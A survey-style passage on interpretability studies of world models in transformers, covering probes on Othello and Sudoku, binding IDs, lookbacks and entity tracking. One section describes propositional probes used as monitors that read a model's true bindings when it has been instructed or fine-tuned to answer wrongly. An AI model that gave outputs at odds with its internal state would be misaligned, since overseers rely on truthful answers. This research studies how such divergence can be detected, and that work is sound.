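| What the probes had to predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether digit d could go in this cell | 729 | 100% |
| Whether digit d is in this row, column or box | 243 | 100% |

The perfect scores for the second and third families are connected. For a given cell and digit, let r be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row and 0 if not, and define c and b in the same way for the column and the box. The digit is a candidate only if all three are 0, in which case 1 − r − c − b is 1. Otherwise the sum is 0 or less. A linear probe can compute this sum, so it can also read all the candidates from a model that encodes the 243 facts about rows, columns and boxes.

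The geometry of the candidate probes fits this account. If the facts about a digit lie along perpendicular directions of equal strength, each candidate direction is the negative sum of the three directions for the cell's row, column and box. The cosine similarity between two cells' candidate directions should then be 1/3 if the cells share only a row, only a column or only a box, and 2/3 if they share both a row and a box. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and about 0 for cells that share nothing.

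The 243 facts do not determine which digit is in each cell. Placing 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4 produces the same facts as placing them in row 2, column 1 and row 1, column 4, because both arrangements put a 5 in the same two rows, columns and boxes. No probe could distinguish the arrangements using these facts alone. The model also has to avoid filled cells, so it must get their locations from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the earlier tokens.

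To test whether the model uses the facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took its state before a move and its state after the digit was placed. They copied from the later state to the earlier one only the components that represent the digit as being in the cell's row, column and box. The model should then stop predicting the move, and its top prediction did change in 99% of cases. This is limited evidence, because several moves are often available at once and a small change to the state can make another one the top prediction. The top prediction also changed in at least 95% of cases at every layer, including early layers where the representation had not yet formed.

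The size of the effect is more informative. The original move's score, before conversion to a probability, fell from 16.8 to about −8 at layer 4, where the representation appears, and fell less in the earliest layers. A comparison with random directions would strengthen the result, and Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they used only one patching method.

Other interventions were more specific. Some attention heads in the middle layers each lower the scores of digits already present in particular rows, columns or boxes. Replacing the output of one such head with its average made illegal moves more likely in the area that head covers, but not in a comparable area elsewhere. In the last layer, 91 neurons detect cells with only one remaining candidate, with one or two neurons for each cell. When a board had two such cells, disabling the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill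 lowered the probability of that move by 0.59 and barely affected the score of the move in the other cell.

The 243 facts also stayed readable as the model filled in the grid, so they meet the definition of a world model even though they are not a picture of the grid. If Kniazev and Fijalkow had stopped after the first 81 probes, they would have concluded that the model represents the puzzle only roughly. As with black and white in Othello, the failed probe tested for a structure that the model doesn't use. A low score is evidence against one proposed structure, and the rules of the domain may suggest a better one. Researchers who try many structures may find one that fits by accident, so the interventions matter as much as the perfect scores.

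### Do two routes to the same board count as the same?

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello position, after which the same continuations are legal. A model that represents the position should predict the same legal continuations after each of these sequences. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test that uses only the model's predictions.

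They use a variant of Connect-4 to show why checking only the next move is not enough. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Two positions may allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills up in one of them, so the test must compare longer continuations.

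For two sequences that lead to the same position, Vafa and colleagues generate 30 continuations from one and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. It accepts a move if it gives it a probability above 1%, and a single disagreement counts as a failure. For sequences that lead to different positions, they check whether the model finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. They applied both tests to Li and colleagues' original model and to a second version trained on about 112,000 games from human tournaments:

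| | Trained on random games | Trained on tournament games |
|---|---|---|
| Same position treated alike | 98% | 0% |
| Distinguishing continuations found | 100% | 27% |
| Games legal throughout, with 1% of moves replaced | 99% | 66% |
| Games legal throughout, with 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The 0% may somewhat understate how well the tournament model tracks the board. The order of human players' moves may reveal habits that help predict their next move, so a good predictor of human play might treat two routes to the same position differently. It might also give weak but legal moves a probability below 1%. Neither possibility explains the last two rows, where the model soon played illegal moves after Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Earlier probe results had also suggested a problem, as Li and colleagues' best non-linear probe misread 9.4% of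 squares in the tournament model, or about six per board, compared with about one per board in the other model.

High probe accuracy does not guarantee success on the test either. Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions through Manhattan. In the model trained on random walks, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time, but the model's predictions treated two routes to the same intersection alike in only half of cases. In puzzles about who sits where, which are closer to ordinary text, GPT-4 found the seating arrangement whenever the clues fully specified it, but passed the same-state test for only 21% of states.

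### Predicting orbits without learning about forces

Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Newton's laws also explained their motion and applied to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts sequences also learns underlying principles that apply to new problems. They tested what the model then learns easily by training it further on many small sets of examples in which the answer depends only on the true state, and checking how it generalises. A model organised around the state should give similar answers for similar states.

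They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. It predicted the force badly at the remaining points. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of which involved only the cosine of a cosine of one mass. A comparison method that received the true state recovered Newton's law each time.

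In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the planet's mass. The model therefore didn't need to learn that mass from the positions, which may have been impossible because a planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motions, and the resulting formula was just as wrong.

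For Othello, they gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and used openings made of the same moves in different orders, so that the model could not succeed by noting which squares had been played. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to sequences that reach the same position, and 0.62 for distinguishing different positions. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had therefore not helped the first transformer treat each position as a unit. All five types of network they tested gave more similar answers to different boards when those boards allowed the same next moves.

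These results don't necessarily conflict with the board representation that Nanda and colleagues found, because the tests measure different things. A model's activations can contain the board along with much else, including the order of the moves, and further training on 100 examples may teach the model to use any of this information. The model could then use the board to choose legal moves but rely on other information when it learns something new. If so, one should be careful about inferring from a decodable board that a model will apply it to other tasks.

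### What happens when a move breaks the rules?

A model of how a game develops should respond differently to legal and illegal moves. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games and divided illegal moves into three kinds: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move legal only for the opponent.

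They first checked that the model's internal board follows the rule about trapped discs. From each of 1,000 positions, they compared a move that turns over one particular disc with another legal move that leaves it alone. The reading of that disc's owner differed greatly between the two, by 14 units on a scale of log-odds. (They read the board with a tensor product probe, which separates the square from what is on it.)

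The cumulative probability of an illegal move stayed low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. The risk at any single move was much smaller. When Cao and colleagues generated 1,000 games by sampling moves according to the model's probabilities, 11.5% contained an illegal move. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01% because they counted only the model's most probable move.

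Cao and colleagues then inserted illegal moves into games and tried to detect them from the activations at layer 5. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random illegal move as more suspicious than a random legal one, so guessing scores 0.5. A linear probe trained on labelled examples scored 0.94, and a detector that used no labels scored 0.68. The second detector uses the finding that activations tend to change less than usual between moves after a violation. It worked better for moves that trapped no pieces (0.76) than for moves to occupied squares (0.60). Measuring the change in sparse autoencoder features raised its overall score to 0.75.

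The probe's score shows that the activations carry information about legality. The smaller changes are harder to interpret, because any unfamiliar input may cause them. The unlabelled detector has limited practical use so far, since it flagged 37% of comparable legal moves at the chosen threshold. Cao and colleagues did not test whether pushing the activations towards "illegal" changes which moves the model plays.

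### Several sets of rules in one model

Ordinary text describes worlds with different rules. To study this in a small setting, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (*MetaOthello*, 2026) trained eight-layer transformers on pairs of games. One game was always a version of Othello, and the other might differ in its rules or only in the names of its squares.

In the simplest pair, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The probe directions for the two games were no more alike than random ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. A single rotation, applied at any layer except the last, turned the states for an ordinary game into states from which the model predicted the right moves under the scrambled names. Rotations preserve distances, so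 the two sets of states had nearly the same structure even though the games shared no names for their squares.

In another game, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line. The same record can therefore produce a different board in each game, and you can't tell from the record which board is right until someone makes a move that only one game allows. The model used largely the same directions for both boards. Editing the model's board for one game worked almost as well with probes trained on the other game as with probes trained on the same game. The directions differed mainly for squares whose contents were likely to differ between the two games.

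Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a small circuit in layers 4 and 5. The MLP in layer 4 marks the squares where the two boards conflict, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this information on. The researchers steered this circuit on undecided records and measured the probability on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello had 48% of this probability without steering, and steering could raise their share to 68% or lower it to 1%. Steering a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

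The model did not always represent both readings of an ambiguous record. In a third game, DelFlank, players remove trapped discs and may play next to any disc of their own. Random DelFlank games soon include moves that ordinary Othello forbids, so only about 19 of 20 million training games would still be compatible with both sets of rules at move 10. On such records, probes could read the ordinary board with 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank figure to 77%, whereas steering at layer 5 hardly changed the predicted moves. The model's early layers had already settled on ordinary Othello, the far more likely reading. Whether a model represents both readings therefore seems to depend on how often its training rewarded doing so.

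### Hidden skill and hidden cards

The record of an Othello game fully determines the board, but other records leave part of the situation hidden. According to *Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), Karvonen found in 2024 that language models trained on chess games represent both the board and an estimate of the players' skill, which the moves reveal only indirectly.

Kamel and colleagues studied poker, where players cannot see each other's cards. They trained a model with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. Linear probes identified the type of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and non-linear probes did so with about 98%. The researchers also hid every private card except one player's and trained a non-linear probe to predict that player's chance of winning. Its predictions had a 0.59 correlation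 with estimates from simulations.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Othello. The type of a hand follows from cards that the record names, and both kinds of information were easiest to read in the earliest layers. A flexible probe could therefore have computed the type from the cards, even if the model had not. The main experiments include no untrained model for comparison and no interventions, so they don't show that the model estimates its chances of winning or uses such an estimate to predict the betting.

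## How does a model keep track of which property belongs to which thing?

The sentence "The red box holds the key, the blue box holds the coin" mentions two colours and two objects. As in Anna's story, the sum of their vectors wouldn't show which box holds what. Suppose red is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), key is (1, 2) and coin is (3, 1). Their sum is (5, 4), and it stays (5, 4) if the key and the coin change places. Researchers call the task of distinguishing such scenes the binding problem.

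### Multiplying roles by fillers

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed to multiply vectors before adding them. Each box is a role, and whatever it holds is the filler of that role. Multiplying every number in the role's vector by every number in the filler's vector gives a small table, called a tensor product and written with the sign ⊗. Here red ⊗ key has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), and blue ⊗ coin has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1). The sum of these tables represents the scene:

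| Scene | Plain sum | Sum of tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| Key in red box, coin in blue box | (5, 4) | rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) |
| Coin in red box, key in blue box | (5, 4) | rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) |

To find what the red box holds, we multiply each row by the matching number in the vector for red and add the results. For the first scene, this gives 1 × (1, 2) + 0 × (3, 1) = (1, 2), which is the vector for the key.

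This works perfectly only if the role vectors are at right angles. If blue were (0.6, 0.8), the same calculation would give the key plus 0.6 times the coin, or (2.8, 2.6). That point is closer to the coin than to the key, so a model with overlapping roles could get the contents wrong.

A table of numbers can be written out as one long vector, so a residual stream has room for one. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for this structure in Othello-GPT, whose board earlier researchers had read with 192 separate directions, one for each state of each square. Their probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state (empty, mine or yours), and a linear map that turns the model's activations into a table B:

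score for a square and a state = rᵀBf

With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe read the board with 99% accuracy, using 58% as many parameters as the separate directions. A standard method of compressing those directions, which ignores the division into squares and states, reached 85% at the same size. The vectors for squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of their nearest neighbours were neighbours on the board, and the distance between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The last figure fell to 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same positions, so part of the layout comes from the probe and from which positions occur in games.

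Changing one product in the table also changed the predicted moves correctly. This result adds little, because the directions it produces nearly match the ones earlier researchers used to edit the board. Lee and colleagues show that Othello-GPT's many directions share a structure, but they do not claim that the model itself computes tensor products. A model could have directions with that structure without ever handling squares and states separately.

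### Matching tags

A model that reads text doesn't have to pack the whole scene into one vector, because it keeps a separate vector at every token. It could therefore mark the tokens that belong together. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such marks, which they call binding IDs, in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. In their main task, the text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a question then asks which city one of them lives in. They propose that the model adds a tag to each name and each country:

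vector at the kth name = (vector for the name) + b(k)
vector at the kth country = (vector for the country) + b′(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag goes with Bob's. The tags help only because each token keeps its own vector. If the model added all four vectors together, the total would again be the same no matter who lived in which country.

Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the vector for a country in one text with the vector for the country in the same position in another text. LLaMA-30b then gave the new country's capital for the person whose country had been replaced, and its usual answer for the other person. So the vector for a country doesn't seem to contain the name of the person who lives there.

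They then changed the tags alone. They averaged the difference between the second country's vector and the first country's over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out and only the difference between the tags remained. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags. The table gives the share of answers that still fit the original text, after a correction for the model's general preference for some answers:

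| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing, because an intervention that just damaged the vectors would do more damage when applied twice. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

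Tags also transferred between tasks. With three pairs, tags from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" worked in the original task with 87% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags. Tags from a task about coloured shapes reached 71%, and random tags reached 31%, about chance. In the "respectively" sentences, the names are next to each other rather than next to their countries, so the tags don't just mark words in the same sentence.

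In LLaMA-13b, combinations of the model's usual tags also worked, provided that the two pairs' tags were far enough apart. When the tags were close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, as if the model could no longer distinguish the pairs.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in Tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. When the model processed a list of multiple-choice options, the vectors at the end of an option's text also contained that option's letter. Copying these vectors was enough to change which letter went with which option. The model had joined the letter and the option directly instead of giving them matching tags.

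### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps by which Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses such tags to find an answer, and also studies Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

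Prakash and colleagues propose that the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. The model copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", next to the ID for "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs also reach the final token. Attention heads there find the earlier token with matching IDs and retrieve the ID for "second drink", a step the researchers call a binding lookback. The model then uses that ID to find the word "coffee", which they call the answer lookback.

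To test this, they wrote a second story with the characters and objects in reverse order and new drinks, so that Carla's cup came first and held tea. They then copied the final token's vector from this story into the run on the original. From layer 56 of 80 onwards, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the vector contained the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the vector evidently contained something like "first drink", which in the original story was beer.

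Swapping the IDs at the drink tokens in layers 33 to 38 also made the model name the other drink. When the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model uses another ID to retrieve information about Carla when answering questions about Bob's beliefs. Without such a sentence, a record of who filled what is enough to answer the questions, so the simpler stories test binding more than beliefs. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results may not explain its failures.

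### When position is not enough

A mechanism based on order can easily handle stories with two characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three signals. It tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Suppose the original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the final token's vector from the second run into the first, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Each signal then leads to a different answer:

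| Signal | What the copied vector specifies | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The second pair | Jam |
| Word identity | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Direct pointer | The place where "pie" occurs | Pie |

The direct pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. Copying the vector no longer produced that answer, as expected if the vector held a pointer, because the original contained no "cod" to point to. When they copied the vector one layer later, the model answered "cod", so it was able to name a food absent from the original text.

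With 20 groups, position determined almost all of gemma-2-2b-it's answers when it pointed to the first or last group, but only about 20% of them when it pointed to a group in the middle. Many other answers came from groups close to the right position, as if the model's information about position were only approximate.

In the middle of the list, the other two signals matter more, and which one dominates depends on the answer's position in its group. When the answer comes last, as in "What does Tim love?", the model relies mostly on word identity. When it comes first, as in "Who loves tea?", the model uses the direct pointer, because the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later in the text. When the answer is in the middle of a group of three, the model uses both signals.

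The researchers also built a simple formula that adds the three signals together, with position spread out over neighbouring groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its predictions of gemma-2-2b-it's answer probabilities scored 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone. That comparison is a little unfair to position, because the position-only formula puts all the probability on a single group, which scores worse than spreading it equally over all groups (0.50). A spread-out position signal alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so the other two signals still improve the predictions, but by less than the gap between 0.44 and 0.95.

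In all these experiments, the researchers made the signals point to different answers. In ordinary text they point to the same answer, so a model can often answer correctly even when one of them is weak. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, word identity had less effect, and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

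### Reading whole statements

If tags show which words belong together, researchers should be able to use them to read complete statements from a model's activations. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) does this with Tulu-2-13b. The texts describe two people, each with a country, a favourite food and an occupation. Linear probes first identify the names, countries, foods and occupations at individual tokens. The method then assigns each country, food and occupation to the name whose tag is most similar, which produces statements such as *lives in(Anna, Italy)*.

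The hard part was finding the directions that contain the tags. Feng and colleagues looked for directions in which small changes to a name and a country together most affected the model's ability to match them. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap which country the model matched to each of two people. These directions also worked for a third person, although the researchers had found them using texts about two.

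The method's score is the number of correct statements it produced divided by the number of distinct statements in its output and the true list combined. When it used directions from Distributed Alignment Search instead, it scored only 0.35 on the simplest texts. A method that read every value correctly but assigned them all to one person would score 0.33, so those directions barely helped with binding.

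The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also tested them in cases where the model's own answers were misleading:

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 0.99 |
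| Short stories after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction came before the text, so it could have changed how the model encoded the people and their properties, but it seems to have changed only the answers. One could also say that the model was following the instruction, not misrepresenting anything. Training the model to answer wrongly is a more serious test because it changed the model's weights. The probes still recovered most of the statements after the training, but they got all six right for only 9% of the texts, down from 26% before.

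In a test of gender bias, the texts stated the genders of two people whose occupations either fit or contradicted stereotypes. The model's answers were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, and the probes' accuracy also fell, but by much less. The bias therefore seems to affect the binding as well as the answers, so a monitor that reads the bindings would also be somewhat biased.

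The probes also cover only 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. In a text about three people, the similarity of the tags didn't clearly separate the second person from the third.

### Does an order tag match the situation or the text?

The order in which a text mentions two boxes is a fact about the text, not the boxes, and Prakash and colleagues' experiment shows that at least one of the signals follows the text. The question is about Carla's cup in both stories, so if the copied vector had meant "whatever is in Carla's cup", the answer would have stayed "coffee". Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found the same kind of signal when a text adds objects to a box later on. CodeLlama-13B passes on order information about the added objects in much the same directions as for the original ones.

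But a structural correspondence can exist even if the tags don't resemble anything in the situation. If the key's tag matches the red box's tag because the key is in the red box, then the match corresponds to "in", even if the tags only mean "first" and "second". Exchanging the tags shows that the model uses this match to answer.

Why two tags match remains uncertain. In "The red box holds the key, the blue box holds the coin", the boxes and their objects appear in the same order. A model that always paired first with first would give the right answers without encoding which box holds what. Sentences with "respectively" don't rule this out, because they also list the items in matching order.

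A better test would use a text such as "There is a red box and a blue box. The latter holds the coin and the former holds the key." Here the key is the second object mentioned but is in the first box. If the tags reflect which object is in which box, the key's tag should match the red box's, and swapping the tags of the key and the coin should reverse the model's answers. If the tags reflect the order of mention, the key's tag should match the blue box's. If the model still answers correctly in that case, something other than the tags must link each object to its box.

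Feng and colleagues have partly done this. In a text about Greg and Laura, "the former" had the same tag as Greg and "the latter" the same tag as Laura, whichever phrase came first. This suggests that the tags follow the situation rather than the word order, but the evidence consists of plots for a few example texts. In a larger analysis, inserting long phrases between names and countries did not affect the probes' results, but changing the order of the names and countries had some effect. The model's own answers also became less reliable when the order was unusual, so the influence of order is probably not just a fault of the probes.

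A model's errors could provide another test. Suppose a text describes 20 boxes by going round a room in a circle, so that the first and last boxes stand side by side. A model that tracked boxes by their places in the room should sometimes confuse those two, while one that relied on order of mention should confuse boxes mentioned consecutively. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that errors cluster around neighbouring groups in the list, but their lists of who loves what have no layout other than the order of the words, so they can't distinguish these two possibilities.

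## Does a model update its representation when the described situation changes?

If a language model has bound the key to the red box in Anna's story, that binding no longer matches the story once she moves the key. To track the key's location, the model has to combine the binding with the new sentence. It could do this immediately, or it could keep the two facts separate and combine them only if it is later asked where the key is.

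### Beakers and boxes

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) argued that language models track the state of a story as it changes. The study used BART and T5, whose encoders read a text in both directions, so the vectors for an early sentence can reflect later ones, unlike in GPT or Llama models. In one task, the text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe on the vectors for a beaker's initial description correctly identified its contents after the instructions about 75% of the time, compared with 62.7% for guessing that nothing had changed.

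They also took two texts describing the same beakers, one ending with an instruction that empties the first beaker and the other with one that empties the second. They copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first, which should make the model treat both beakers as empty. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both being empty in 75.4% of cases, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original texts. BART showed a similar but weaker effect.

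Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, examined which cases the probe got right. In 87.6% of cases, the beaker either still had its initial contents or had ended up empty, which a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" can reveal. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases but in only 3.1% of the rest. The copying experiment has a similar weakness. A single instruction did all the emptying, so the experiment shows that the models used an update, but not that they could combine several.

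Kim and Schuster therefore designed a harder task, with seven numbered boxes, up to three objects in each, and up to 12 sentences that add, remove or move objects. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) still gave a box's complete contents correctly more than a quarter of the time after seven changes to that box. All the GPT-3.5 models they tested had been trained on large amounts of code, and all did better than the GPT-3 models. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) then compared base models with versions trained further on code. Kim and Schuster also found that T5 learned the task almost perfectly after fine-tuning, while a copy trained from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty.

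### Collecting the facts when the question comes

A correct answer doesn't show at what point the model combined the facts. Tang and colleagues studied this with the box task, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. One of their texts places an apple in Box 0, a peach in Box 1, a clock and a jar in Box 2, and one object in each of four other boxes. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2 and moves the apple to Box 1. The text ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple.

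If the model updates its representation of every box as it reads, the vector at the last word should encode where every object is. If it gathers facts only once the text names the box in question, here Box 1, that vector should encode the contents of Box 1 and little about the others. Tang and colleagues trained two linear probes for each of 100 objects. One predicted which box the object was in, if any, and the other only whether it was in the box in question.

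For objects that the text mentioned, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy at every layer (chance is about 0.12), while the probes for the queried box came close to 0.9 (chance is 0.5). Further probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the vector carries some information about the other boxes' contents, but not about which of those boxes holds which object. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

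The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes identify the contents of the queried box, because most objects are not in that box and correctly marking them absent raises the score. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were in it.

The model could also store a running state at earlier words. Each sentence about a change ends with a box number, and by then the model has read everything it needs to work out that box's new contents. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the box numbers detected only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their predicted objects were actually there. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%.

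At the last word, the box's earlier contents and its final contents became readable at around the same layers. This is evidence against the remaining sequential possibility, that the model applies the changes one after another as it goes through its layers, because the earlier contents should then be readable in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel when the question arrives.

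The models were not very good at the task, which limits how far this conclusion generalizes. With the bare prompt used in the probing experiments, CodeLlama-13B gave a box's exact contents in 1% to 23% of cases, depending on how many changes affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 26% to 56%. The analysis of layers used only texts that the model completed correctly, but a model that tracks boxes reliably might still work differently.

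Othello-GPT updates its representation of the board after every move and uses it to predict the next move. But the next word of an ordinary text rarely depends on the contents of seven boxes, so training may do little to make a language model keep its representations of them all up to date.

### Adding an object and removing one

The model doesn't need to revise its existing bindings when an object is added. It can store "the watch is in Box 1" alongside the binding for the peach and look up both. Tang and colleagues found that it does this with the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues saw in stories about who filled which cup. Early attention heads link an object's place in the text to its box number, and late heads use this link to find the object.

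CodeLlama-13B uses many of the same late attention heads for original and added objects. The early heads are mostly different, but they perform the same function, and either set can largely replace the other. When a text added objects to a box, the model's first answer was correct 91% of the time, but it gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the added ones.

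Removal is harder because the model must avoid naming an object that the text has mentioned. Tang and colleagues compared the scores of possible next words with and without a removal sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's score less, so that object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker when the removed object had been in a different box from the one in the question.

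Probes could read a "removed" tag both at the object's name and at the box number in the removal sentence. Erasing the tag at the object's name made the model name the object again, while erasing it at the box number did not change the answer. So the tag the model uses seems to record a property of the object ("the jar is gone"), whereas the situation contains a relation between the object and a box ("the jar is no longer in Box 2").

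In the original task, every object is in only one box, so a global tag always gives the right result. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail on three new kinds of text and tested 300 examples of each. Where the model wrongly left out the object, they erased the tag in one layer to see whether the object came back:

| Text | Correct answer | Object wrongly missing: CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B | Failures repaired |
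|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Someone removes the hat from Box 0. | Box 3 still has the hat | 84%, 49% | 66%, 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Someone removes the pill from Box 0. | Box 3 still has a pill | 56%, 27% | 73%, 74% |
| Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. | Box 0 has the peach | 62%, 1% | 24%, 50% |

The text about the hat is not an entirely fair test, because a reader might think the writer meant the hat in Box 3. The text about the two pills doesn't have this ambiguity, and there the tag accounts for most of the failures. In the peach text, the model also has to work out that the putting came after the removing, and erasing a tag doesn't provide that information. Llama-3.1-70B failed on only about three of these texts, so its 50% means little. The predictions were about texts unlike those in the original task, so their success is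 better evidence for the global tag than another accurate probe would have been.

The tag is probably not a side effect of training on code. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which Tang and colleagues classify as models without code pretraining, also lowered the rank of objects removed from other boxes.

### What a decoder can supply

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, November 2026) uses stories from bAbI, simple texts in which people walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. Liu recorded Qwen2.5-7B's vector at the full stop of every sentence and tried to recover the location of each object at that moment. A linear probe got 42.0% of the locations right. A more elaborate decoder got 98.1%, and 97.3% when it used only the text so far. These results seem at first to show the running state that Tang and colleagues could not find.

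The elaborate decoder doesn't predict object locations directly. It predicts where each person is and who is holding each object, and then applies a fixed rule:

If someone is holding the object, it is where that person is. If nobody is, it stays where it was.

The decoder also contains a transition model, which scores how likely each person's location and each object's holder are to change from one sentence to the next. In a short story of the same kind, the work divides up as follows:

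| Sentence | What the sentence tells us by itself | What the decoder carries over | Where the milk is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary goes to the kitchen. | Mary is in the kitchen | – | Unknown |
| Mary picks up the milk. | Mary has the milk | Mary is in the kitchen | Kitchen |
| John goes to the office. | John is in the office | Mary is in the kitchen with the milk | Kitchen |
| Mary goes to the garden. | Mary is in the garden | Mary has the milk | Garden |
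| Mary puts down the milk. | Nobody has the milk | Mary is in the garden | Garden |
| Mary goes to the office. | Mary is in the office | The milk was in the garden | Garden |

A decoder that can recognise the event in each sentence can work out the rest of the situation itself. In Liu's results, a decoder with the rule but no transition model got 46.2% of object locations right. Adding a transition model with the same scores for every sentence raised this to 67.4%, because it captured objects' tendency to stay where they are. Letting the scores depend on the current sentence, so that the decoder could detect when an object had moved, raised it to 98.1%.

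Liu then replaced Qwen's internal states with the input vectors for the words of the current sentence, from before any layer had processed them. These contain no information about earlier sentences, yet the decoder scored 98.5%, so the 98.1% is not evidence that Qwen tracked anything. The score was also similar for other language models (98.0% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 97.2% for Llama-3.1-8B), as we would expect if the decoder did the tracking. This is a version of Newman's problem, in which researchers find structure that they supplied themselves.

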